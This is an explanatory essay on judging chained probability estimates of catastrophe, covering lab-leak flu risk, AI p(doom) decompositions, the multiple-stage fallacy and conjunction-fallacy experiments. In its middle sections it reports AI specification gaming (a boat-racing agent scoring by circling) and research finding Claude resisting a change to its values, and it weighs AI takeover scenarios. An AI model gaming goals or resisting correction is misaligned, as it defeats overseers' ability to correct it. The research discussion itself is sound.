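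The adjustment for ferrets is small, but it raises the question of whether a claim about one animal can substitute for a claim about another. Buhnerkempe, Gostic and their colleagues examined this by comparing 240 ferret and human studies. Lipsitch and Inglesby add that scientists had justified the research by its value for predicting which viruses threaten humans, which makes it awkward to argue that the results are poor evidence about humans when assessing risk. In their hypothetical example, a quarter of the modified strains are highly dangerous to people and the rest are weakened. The pandemic risk should then be multiplied by about 25%, which leaves most of the concern in place.

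Three months later, in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, Fouchier (2015) agreed with them that his factor of ten needs further analysis, that vaccines are not readily available for some of the bird flu viruses, and that safety measures cannot stop someone from removing a virus on purpose. He did not withdraw either factor of 100, which affect his result far more.

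### The same words in different units

Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures also need checking, because two of their sources give infection rates that differ by a factor of about 170. Records from the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) show three accidental infections in 634,500 hours of work in its level 3 laboratories between 1982 and 2003, or about 1% per full-time worker-year. The CDC reports give four infections in 70,000 person-years. Both rates are per person per year, but the CDC total includes everyone with permission to enter, at all safety levels, however little time they spent inside, while NIAID counted hours actually worked. For a laboratory with ten full-time workers, the NIAID rate implies nearly a 10% chance of an infection each year, against 0.2% from the CDC reports. Fouchier prefers the CDC figures because they are more recent and probably reflect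 better safety practice. That is a fair point, but the difference in period is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

A rate per laboratory-year also has to be multiplied by the number of laboratories and years to give the risk from the whole field. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time*, assumed 30 laboratories working for ten years, or 300 laboratory-years. He multiplied this by Fouchier's infection rate of one in a million and gave each infection a 10% chance of starting a pandemic, for a total risk of 3 in 100,000. Fouchier objected to the 10% and to the number of laboratories. With six laboratories and Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, the risk over ten years would be roughly 0.6% to 6%.

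The death toll also depends on what counts as a case. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiply seven billion people by the share that a pandemic infects (24% to 38%) and by a fatality rate of 1% to 60%. The 60% comes from confirmed cases of H5N1 bird flu, but the infected share includes people who never see a doctor. Fouchier argues that the true fatality rate may be far lower because nobody records the mild cases. Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that there is little evidence of many missed cases. They also give the wrong figure for the low end of the death toll, 2 million. The multiplication gives about 17 million, which fits their later figures for expected deaths.

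### Who knows how the links connect

The two links in this chain require different specialists. A biosafety officer may know how often workers catch infections, and an epidemiologist may know how influenza spreads through a city. But the second link is the probability that influenza spreads from a laboratory worker who is probably vaccinated and may be in quarantine, and neither specialist would necessarily learn that from their work. Fouchier knew his laboratory's precautions in detail, but the largest reductions in his estimate concern what happens after those precautions fail.

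Dividing up a review has the same drawback. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific later produced a report of about a thousand pages on the risks and benefits of this research. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, had less than a month to respond and limited himself to the chapter on biosafety. Reviewers who each take one chapter can all approve their own and miss a mistake in how the chapters fit together. An analyst can make this less likely by showing each specialist the links on either side of their own and asking what they would have to assume about those links.

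Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Fouchier declared his funding and a patent. Lipsitch and Inglesby had publicly argued for the moratorium, and they wanted people without a stake to direct the official assessment. An analyst may give less weight to a source with a stake, but using the wrong total or counting a vaccine twice is a mistake regardless of who makes it.

### Working backwards from the conclusion

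Sometimes there is no published figure for a link at all. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, split the risk from AI into four probabilities. Transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than humans, arrives within a chosen period (p1). It takes over the most important decisions (p2). Its goals conflict with human flourishing (p3). Or its goals are good at first, but nobody can correct them when they later go wrong (p4). Each probability supposes the earlier steps, and there are two routes to disaster:

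p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

They knew of no expert estimates for the four components, so they chose values that roughly reproduce the overall figures of well-known people. They warn readers not to attribute the values to those people. Three of their scenarios give overall figures of 15% to 20%. The last two columns of this table follow from their formula.

| Scenario | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | Doom | Doom if transformative AI is certain to arrive | AI takes over and humanity flourishes |
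|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 38% | 6% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 11% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 15% | 65% |

With four unknowns and only one number to match, many sets of values fit equally well. News that transformative AI had arrived would double the risk in the first scenario but leave it unchanged in the other two. The chance of a good outcome under AI control ranges from 6% to 65% across the three scenarios. Someone who knows only that a person's overall estimate is 20% can't tell which scenario that person believes.

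Fitted links also add no evidence for the conclusion. If an analyst picks four numbers because they multiply to about 20%, the product just restates the analyst's original opinion. Splitting the question also loses its usual benefits, because two people cannot find the link they disagree about if neither of them supplied the links. Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk a society should accept in return for faster growth, and what it should pay to avoid the risk. A range of illustrative values is enough for that purpose, so the values don't need to be right.

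The overall figures don't always fit either. Growiec and Prettner note that p(doom) usually refers to extinction this century, but their formula also counts permanent disempowerment. They report the AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate as 0% in their text and below 0.01% in their table, while another paper cites a post in which he put it below 1%. An analyst who fitted the chain's links to the 1% figure could get a risk a hundred times higher than one who used the table.

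At least one of the four components has published forecasts. Growiec and Prettner cite a median arrival date of 2032 from the forecasting site Metaculus and 2047 from a survey of AI researchers. A median of 2047 means a 50% probability of arrival by then, so analysts could use 50% for p1 if their period ends in 2047 and the survey's definition of AI is as demanding as their own.

### Strong evidence for one link, thin evidence for the next

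Where specialists have given no probabilities, an analyst can still look at the evidence for each link. Rose Hadshar did this in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, drawing on published research and interviews with six researchers who worked on the subject. She did not interview any sceptics of the argument, so their view of the evidence is missing from the interviews.

She found strong evidence for specification gaming, in which an AI system satisfies the literal wording of a goal but not its purpose. One collection listed more than 70 examples. In a boat-racing game, an OpenAI system earned points by driving in circles and hitting targets instead of finishing the race. In a real health-care system, a program that predicted medical costs rated Black patients as less sick than they were, because hospitals had spent less on them.

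The evidence was thinner for goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it afterwards. All the examples Hadshar found came from demonstrations, and she could not rule out that the systems had simply learned a poor rule of thumb. For power-seeking, there were strong theoretical arguments and some formal proofs, but in 2023 she knew of no convincing example outside toy environments.

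An analyst could easily apply the strong rating for specification gaming to the wrong premise. The examples show that AI systems often exploit badly specified goals. The premise in the chain is that they will do so severely enough to cause a catastrophe, in systems that people have trusted with important work, and Hadshar says the evidence for that is unclear. Seventy small failures raise the probability of an eventual large one, but we can't work out by how much from the count alone.

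Hadshar's verdict on power-seeking is also now partly out of date. Growiec and Prettner cite work from 2024 in which Greenblatt and colleagues observed Claude, Anthropic's language model, resisting a change to its values. Hadshar lists protecting current goals as a form of power-seeking, so there is now evidence from a commercial model as well as from toy environments. This evidence is relevant to whether such systems will resist correction, but much less so to Carlsmith's fourth premise, which requires deployed systems to do something like a trillion dollars of damage.

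### Experts who have not met the question

An expert in AI may be the wrong person to ask about a particular link. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. He asked how well they knew several terms from AI safety and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI. He did not ask for probabilities, so his results cannot supply the probability for a link, but they help in choosing whom to ask.

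Many respondents did not know the relevant ideas. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Field writes in his summary that only 21% had heard of it, but in his results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

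People who knew AI safety terms tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Only about 25 people knew the term, though, and the overall relationships were weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

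Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. That may be true, but worried people are also more likely to read about AI safety. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that supported the survey, and they probably make up a large part of the familiar group. Reading a short passage about AI barely changed respondents' views. Respondents could also have thought about the idea without knowing the term, since 51% agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control. The response rate was about 10%, so the sample may not be representative.

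The survey gives a better reason to use different experts for different links. Safety researchers knew more about safety concepts but slightly less about ordinary machine learning. They also agreed more strongly that existing methods can produce AI that outperforms the best human scientists, averaging 3.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.4 for academics and 2.3 for people in industry. An analyst would want the machine-learning specialists' reasons for doubt when assessing a premise about what current methods can achieve, but those specialists may have hardly considered whether people could switch such a system off.

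## Judging each link given the earlier ones, and the charge that the result comes out too low

The analyst has to judge the later links in a chain for a world that may be quite unlike the present one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, thinks people do this so badly that they should avoid estimating in stages.

### Supposing that the earlier links are true

To judge a late link, the analyst assumes that all the earlier ones have come true, works out what else would probably be true in that world, and then estimates the link's probability. The middle step is easy to skip because most people already have an opinion about each link taken alone.

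In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger Jeff Kaufman (2016) gives an example from his estimate of whether cryonics would work for him. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that someone can later revive them, perhaps by scanning the brain and simulating it on a computer. One way this could fail is that the simulation costs too much to run. Kaufman didn't think this failure was very likely, because if everything earlier in the chain has gone well, the world very probably has cheap and powerful computers. The cost looks like a serious obstacle with today's computers.

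It also helps to ask why the earlier links came true. A commenter on the forum that reposted Yudkowsky's essay noted that Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that freezing him and keeping him frozen would go well. If it did go well, the reason would probably be something like cryonics having become a large and successful industry. Such an industry would also pay for research on revival, making the later failures less likely. The commenter thought that nine of the ten remaining probabilities of failure should fall. But Kaufman's estimate had about thirty probabilities, and finding the likely explanation behind each one would be daunting.

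### Silver's forecast

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. An Alignment Forum entry, *multiple stage fallacy*, lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to pass: a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire contests, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance of passing each, and 0.5 to the sixth power is about 1.6%.

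By March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 74% chance of the nomination, which he went on to win. Yudkowsky used the case to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a small number. He thinks the number is usually too small because people update too little on the earlier stages, neglect alternative routes, and are reluctant to give extreme probabilities.

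Yudkowsky suspects that Silver made the first of these mistakes. Silver probably pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates in the spring, when he should have pictured a Trump who had already been beating his rivals for months. Knowing the rule only partly prevents this mistake, because people update less on a success they imagine than on one they see.

An invented candidate shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that his support is solid, in which case he passes each stage with a probability of 90%. Otherwise his support is a fad, and he passes each stage with a probability of 40%. His chance at the first stage is then 50%:

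0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5

Each success makes it more likely that the support is solid, so his chances improve as he goes on.

| Stage | Analyst repeats the first figure | Correct figure, given success so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 58% |
| 3 | 50% | 68% |
| 4 | 50% | 77% |
| 5 | 50% | 83% |
| 6 | 50% | 87% |
| Product | 1.6% | 11% |

The analyst who repeats the first figure for every stage gets an answer seven times too low, even though that figure was correct. After four successes, the candidate has a 72% chance of passing the last two stages, close to Trump's chance in the markets.

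Trump's victory alone doesn't show that Silver made a mistake, since some events with a probability of 2% do happen. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence, but it overstates the mistake somewhat, because market prices reflected the size of Trump's wins and which rivals remained, as well as the fact that he had passed four stages. Correcting only the last two stages would have raised Silver's estimate from 1.6% to 4.6%. To get much higher, he would also have had to expect the middle stages to become easier.

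### Reluctance to give extreme probabilities

Yudkowsky doesn't think alternative routes to the outcome mattered much in Silver's case. He also argues that many people hesitate to give probabilities above 80% or 90%, particularly if they have read about the dangers of overconfidence. This does little harm in a single forecast, but in a long chain the effect compounds and lowers the final probability.

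| Probability given to every link | 5 links | 10 links | 20 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Ten links at 80% each multiply to about 11%, although each link alone sounds likely. If the conclusion really has a probability of 90% and someone divides it into ten links, those links have to average about 99%, and few people would give ten probabilities that high. A sceptic who wants a low number can get one by adding stages. Asking readers for their own probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because they are also reluctant to give extreme ones.

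For example, Yudkowsky reads the 74% for Trump's last two stages as roughly a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates, followed by an 80% chance of winning the convention with them. A forecaster who gave those numbers without a market to cite would have seemed overconfident. Commenters on his essay discussed how being underconfident about each link makes a forecaster overconfident that the conclusion is false, because the final probability ends up too close to zero.

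An analyst can check whether the number of links is lowering the estimate by splitting one link and seeing whether the total changes. Suppose they give 80% to the claim that a company will deploy a certain system, then divide it into three parts (the company finishes the system, regulators allow it, and customers want it) and give each part 80%. The product is 51%. Both figures are estimates of the same claim, so either the original 80% was too high or the three parts should average about 93%.

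### Kaufman's reply and the product rule

Yudkowsky called Kaufman's cryonics estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that he had already explained in a footnote that every probability was conditional on nothing earlier having gone wrong. He had deliberately left out alternative routes because he saw only one likely path to revival. He put physical revival, without a simulation, below 0.1% because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are so toxic. He also denied looking for a low number. He had set a threshold for signing up beforehand, and he says he would have signed up if the estimate had exceeded it.

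He concedes that it is very hard to update fully on imagined successes, and sees this as a reason to trust such estimates less. His first version also had a fault of the kind Yudkowsky describes. It included so many categories for unspecified problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. He fixed this after readers pointed it out.

Staged estimates have a better record in business. Companies estimate what share of people will complete a "conversion funnel", the series of steps that leads, for example, from seeing an advertisement to buying the product. According to Kaufman, multiplying the rates for the steps works fairly well, and much better than guessing the overall rate. But a company can measure what share of the people who reached the checkout went on to pay, and that rate is automatically conditional on the earlier steps because it counts only people who completed them.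 There are no comparable data for a chain about AI, because we have no record of past civilisations that reached its fourth link. The success of funnels is evidence that multiplying works when the inputs are good, but not that people can guess the inputs.

In the discussion of Kaufman's reply, a former participant in the Good Judgement Project recalled that its top forecasters used this method all the time. This counts against Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way, although it is only one person's recollection, and the project's questions were mostly about a much nearer future than catastrophe estimates are.

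The name "fallacy" is also ambiguous. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked whether the fallacy is dividing an event into stages or making the mistakes Yudkowsky lists. Dividing an event into stages can't be a fallacy, because the chain rule is a theorem that holds for any number of links. So a low product is not evidence of a mistake. A critic who thinks an estimate is too low has to identify a link whose probability should be higher, or a route to the event that the links leave out.

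### The same mistake with a list of routes

Long lists can also make an event look too likely. If a catastrophe can happen by any of ten independent routes, each with a probability of 20%, the chance that at least one of them happens is 89%. This is the same calculation as for ten links at 80%, with success and failure swapped. People who won't go above 95% for a link are probably just as reluctant to go below 5% for a route. If each of the ten routes really has a probability of 1%, the chance of a catastrophe is just under 10%, but rounding each route up to 5% raises it to 40%.

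People can also update too little when they list separate routes to a disaster. The probability of each route should be conditional on the earlier routes not having happened, and learning that four routes did not lead to disaster may be a good reason to expect that the fifth won't either. Mistakes are harder to catch in a list of routes because the person listing them often gives no probabilities. They may say only that there are many ways for things to go wrong, which is true of almost anything.

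### Five stages and 2.6%

In 2026, Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made Yudkowsky's charge against an estimate of AI risk by a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Bentham's Bulldog disagreed and listed five things that might prevent that outcome.

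| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training is enough to align them | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods | 70% | 8.1% |
| An AI's failed attempt at something terrible leads people to shut it down | 60% | 3.2% |
| Superintelligent AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

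He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, since he had explicitly supposed at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed. He pointed out that people also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying all the probabilities an argument depends on. He also thought his case differed from Silver's, in which a candidate who has passed three stages will probably pass the rest. Even if AI systems were misaligned and there had been no warning, he didn't think everyone's death would be close to guaranteed.

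Harms thinks he made all three mistakes anyway. One sign is that Bentham's Bulldog defends his result by taking "the outside view on each step", meaning that he falls back on general uncertainty about controversial claims. Harms answers with an absurd chain of his own. To survive superintelligence for a century, humanity has to survive 2026, then 2027 given that it survived 2026, and so on. Nobody knows much about 2093, so 99% might feel like a reasonable guess for that year and for every other. But

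1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

and the guesser now expects doom. A guess of 99.9% would give about 10%. Here it is survival that needs a long series of successes, so middling guesses make catastrophe look too likely instead of too unlikely. The chain also ignores what the condition implies, because people who have lived safely alongside superintelligence for 67 years have probably found a stable way to do it.

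The charge of double counting is more specific, and Harms can support it from the blogger's own list of reasons. By the third stage, ordinary training has failed to align the systems. Yet one of the reasons for optimism at that stage is that we can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The second stage had already supposed that this didn't work. Harms suggests merging the two stages into one with a 91% chance of success, which is what two chances of 70% imply:

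1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91

This is a good test, because someone who accepts two separate estimates of 70% may hesitate to give 91% to the claim that some method of alignment will work and people will use it. If they lower that figure to 80%, the final risk rises from 2.6% to 5.8%.

At the fourth stage, Harms objects that the AI has to be powerful enough to count as superintelligent but weak enough for people to catch it and shut it down. He lists five things that have to go right: the AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. Citing the blogger's own arithmetic that five steps at 80% give about one in three, he considers 60% far too confident.

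That multiple-stage argument has the weakness Harms complains about. Its five steps are strongly connected. If people are frightened enough to unite against an AI and defeat it, they will probably be willing to ban it. He also gives each step the same middling figure. His list may show that 60% is too high, but one in three is no better supported.

Even if we accept his figure, the effect is moderate. Changing the fourth stage from 60% to 33% raises the final risk to 4.4%. We could also lower the third stage to 50%, to remove the double counting, and the fifth to 10%, because an AI that nobody has shut down can build up money, allies and laboratories. The risk would then be about 8%. So the mistakes Harms identifies could easily have made the estimate three times too low, but correcting them still leaves it far less pessimistic than the book.

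Most of the remaining disagreement is about the second stage. If the chance that ordinary training is enough were 30% instead of 70%, the 8% estimate would rise to 19%. Harms says the disagreement he least expects to resolve is over how much to trust this kind of training.

Harms later qualified his criticism of that stage. Bentham's Bulldog had written that "RLHF" might be enough. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Harms took the term literally and argued at length that RLHF has well-known weaknesses and that future developers may hardly use it. A commenter, 1a3orn, pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog was probably using it as shorthand for ordinary alignment methods in general. Harms added a note accepting that he had missed this and could have checked, and that much of that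 part of his reply may fail if the commenter is right.

The correction also strengthens his complaint about double counting. If the second stage covers only RLHF, its failure leaves every other current method available at the third. If it covers ordinary methods in general, the third stage has to depend on something new, and several of the blogger's reasons for optimism there no longer apply. The two stages need a clear boundary before anyone can give the third a conditional probability.

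Harms also lists routes to catastrophe that the five stages leave out: people might misuse an AI that does what they tell it, one hostile system might cause a disaster while all the others behave well, or humans might gradually lose control through economic competition. Bentham's Bulldog does put misuse at 8%, separately from the 2.6%. If the two figures don't overlap, his total risk estimate is nearly 11%, and quoting only the 2.6% leaves out three-quarters of it.

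Harms would replace the five stages with two. The first is whether we build superintelligence, which we might not do, perhaps because a warning frightens us. The second is whether things are still fine if we do build it. This removes the boundary between the alignment stages and leaves fewer places for middling probabilities. But the estimate still isn't neutral because, as with the survival stories, anyone who says 50% when unsure gets an answer that depends on the number of stages. The shorter version also hides most of what the two men argued about.

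### Ten links to transformative AI by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used a longer chain in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* and reached a much lower number. They wrote the paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the probability between 10% and 45%. The contest defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable work at about human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set that cost at $25 an hour and added the word "transformative" because this definition sets a higher bar than human-level intelligence.

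| Link, by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier links | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| 2. AI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| 3. Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| 4. Cheap, good robots are available at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| 5. Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| 6. Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
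| 7. AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| 8. War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| 9. A pandemic doesn't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| 10. A depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The third link lowers the product most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use the human brain to estimate how much computing an AGI needs, but they give only an 80% chance that the true figure is within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's. They estimate that computer hardware in 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain, and expect it to improve by a factor of 100 at most within fifteen years. Combining the two distributions gave them a probability of 16% for this link. Their reasoning for some of the other links is much simpler. For the last one, they suppose a 10% chance of a severe depression over twenty years and a 50% chance that it would delay AGI past 2043.

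Sanders had researched semiconductor physics and worked at OpenAI, and Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. Neither lists robotics, war or regulation among his areas of expertise.

They expected Yudkowsky's objection, and they admit that almost any ten probabilities will have a low product. They identify two mistakes that could make this unfair, neglecting alternative routes and using unconditional probabilities, and say they made neither. On alternative routes, they say their links are general and don't assume any particular algorithm. Their one firm technical assumption is that AGI will run on ordinary electronic chips made in expensive factories.

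Their answer about conditions is more persuasive because they give examples. They put the growth of chip and power production at 46%, and would have put it much lower without assuming the earlier links, since a world that already has AGI would build factories far faster. Assuming the earlier links made other links less likely to hold. People who see that machines can think and are quickly getting cheaper may demand regulation. A rival country that fears for its economy and its army may start a war. Engineered pandemics become more likely as biotechnology becomes easier to use, though natural ones become less likely. Updating on the earlier links can therefore lower a later probability as well as raise it, and Yudkowsky's charge holds only where the earlier links mostly raise the later probabilities.

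They don't answer Yudkowsky's point about middling probabilities. They invite readers to substitute their own figures, and they predict that it will be hard to get above 10%. Yudkowsky would expect the same result whether or not their conclusion was right. Ten links have to average 79% to reach 10%, and 92% to reach the judges' upper figure of 45%. A reader who feels that 92% is too confident for questions about robots or wars will get a low answer whatever the evidence.

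The order of the links causes another problem. If AGI is cheap, good robots are available and factories have already produced enough chips, a war over Taiwan has probably not stopped the chips from being made. Read strictly, the fifth link already rules out much of what the last five cover. In a footnote, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that another order might make more sense in places, such as judging chip production assuming nothing has derailed it. If that is how they arrived at the 46%, the 0.4% needs no correction for this. But if the 46% already allows for wars and depressions, multiplying by the later links counts them twice. Setting the last five links to 100% gives 1.1%, so the estimate could be up to 2.7 times too low. The actual correction would be smaller, because governments could still ban AI from most jobs after the chips exist.

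The 0.4% also can't replace the 65% that Carlsmith gives his first premise, because his APS systems don't have to do nearly all human work and his deadline for them is 2070. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that a single attack with an engineered virus would not require AI to be cheap or good at a wide range of work. They also think transformative AGI is fairly likely by 2100.

All ten links run to 2043, so it is too early to score the forecast. AI systems have become much better at mathematics and programming since 2023, which is a reason to raise the 60% for algorithms. It is weaker evidence about the second link, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were thinking of skills that people learn over years through practice and feedback. Even complete success on the early links would change the product less than one might expect:

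| Links now certain | Product, with the others unchanged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Algorithms | 0.7% |
| Algorithms and fast learning | 1.7% |
| Algorithms, fast learning and low running costs | 10% |

It would be a mistake, though, to leave the other figures unchanged. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the first three links a joint probability of 3.8%. If all three came true by 2030, we would have learned that their view of AI progress was too pessimistic. The 60% for robots and the 46% for chips depend partly on the same view, so the remaining probabilities would have to rise too, as with Trump after his first four stages.

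## What experiments show about long arguments and split questions

Yudkowsky's complaint about the multiple-stage fallacy is that multiplying probabilities makes conclusions look too unlikely. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, he makes nearly the opposite complaint, that extra detail can make a forecast seem more plausible while making it less probable. Both can be right, because people may be too easily convinced when they read six premises as a story, and may get too low a result when they put a number on each premise and multiply. Psychologists have tested both ways of judging since the 1970s, often with students and mostly on questions unrelated to catastrophes.

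### Details that make a story more believable

The probability that two things both happen can't exceed the probability of either one. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called violations of this rule the "conjunction fallacy". In their best-known test, 142 undergraduates read about Linda, a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then chose which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second is a special case of the first, but 85% chose it. Tversky and Kahneman think people judge by how well a description fits Linda, without considering how many possibilities it covers.

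Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist. But when the first statement became "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of a new group of 75 still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Training in statistics helped, though 36% of 64 graduate students with several statistics courses still made the mistake. Medical expertise did not help with medical questions. More than a hundred internists ranked how likely a patient was to have various symptoms, for example after a blood clot in the lung. On average, 91% of them ranked the combination of an unlikely symptom and a typical one as more likely than the unlikely symptom alone.

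The experiment closest to catastrophe forecasting took place in July 1982, at an international congress on forecasting in Istanbul. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events. Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody could have read the first as "a suspension without an invasion".

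These two averages can't both be right, but we can't tell from the experiment which one is wrong. The invasion story may have made the second group too confident, or the first group may have failed to think of an obvious cause. Similarly, someone who raises their estimate of an AI takeover from 1% to 5% after reading a six-step scenario may have been misled by a good story, or may have learned about a route to takeover they had missed.

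People more often make the mistake of rating two events together as more probable than one of them alone when the events are causally connected. In another test, 58% of 115 students rated "Mr F. has had a heart attack and is over 55" as more probable than "Mr F. has had a heart attack", where Mr F. was a randomly chosen man. Only 29% of a second group made the mistake when the person over 55 was an unrelated Mr G. Each step in a catastrophe scenario usually causes the next, so readers who judge the whole story by impression are likely to overrate its probability in the same way.

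Multiplying protects against this, because a product of probabilities can never exceed any of its factors. Asking about the parts helps even without multiplying. In a version of the heart attack question that asked for percentages, 65% of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. This fell to 31% when students first estimated what share of the men were over 55, to 25% when the question asked for a number of men out of 100 instead of a percentage, and to 11% with both changes. An analyst can use both changes by asking about each link separately and in counts, such as 25 winters out of 100. The fallacy can still affect a single link if the analyst explains the premise with a vivid example and people judge the example instead of the premise.

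### Losing track of uncertainty along the way

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of such events. People judged the probability of the series to be too close to that of its individual events, so they overestimated the chance that every event would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

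If eight independent steps each have a 90% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is only 43%, but a person who starts from the 90% figure will guess too high. If a disaster can start in any of eight independent ways, each with a probability of 10%, the chance that at least one happens is 57%, and a person who starts from the 10% figure will guess too low. People who judge by impression should therefore find a single long path to catastrophe too convincing and give too little attention to dangers with many small causes. Tversky and Kahneman similarly argue that scenarios are suited to describing how a plan succeeds through a sequence of likely steps, but not how a careful plan fails, since that can happen in many unlikely ways.

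People may also forget their doubts between one step and the next. *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (Gettys, Kelly and Peterson, 1973) proposes that people who reason in stages pick the most likely answer at one stage and treat it as certain at the next. Schum (1973), introducing the journal issue that carried the paper, described such reasoning as an often lengthy chain from observations to the hypotheses of interest.

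Suppose weather forecasters give a 70% chance of a record storm, and the town below the dam floods in 30% of such storms and 1% of the time otherwise. The probability of a flood is

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 21.3%

Someone who takes the storm as certain will say 30%. The error grows with the number of links. Four links at 70% multiply to 24%, but a person who treats each one as certain before judging the next will end with 70%. The strategy can also make a risk look too small. Carlsmith gave his third premise a probability of 40%, so the best guess is that it is false. Someone who treated that guess as certain would put the risk near zero and never consider the last three premises.

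This mistake is easy to confuse with good practice, because anyone judging a late link has to assume that the earlier ones are true. Yudkowsky criticizes people for not assuming this fully enough. But even someone who fully assumes it at every link can get the wrong answer by forgetting, at the end, that it was only an assumption. Writing down each probability and multiplying them prevents this.

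### Lists of steps and lists of routes

The way an analyst describes an event also affects how likely people judge it to be. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. A description that lists several ways for an event to happen usually gets a higher probability than one that does not, even when both cover the same possibilities. For example, "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" should seem more likely than "death from an accident". Tversky and Koehler call listing the possibilities "unpacking", and unpacking the alternatives to an event makes the event itself seem less likely.

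In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford, who read about a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, one other diagnosis and "none of the above", which received 50% on average. The other half had three more diagnoses on their list. They gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%, and they gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

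In Tel Aviv, 52 expert physicians read about a 67-year-old man with a heart attack, and each judged one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these outcomes has to happen, so the total should be 100%. The excess disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Among 149 medical students in Toronto, those who estimated the chance that the man would survive his hospital stay gave 78% on average, and those who estimated the chance that he would die gave 21%.

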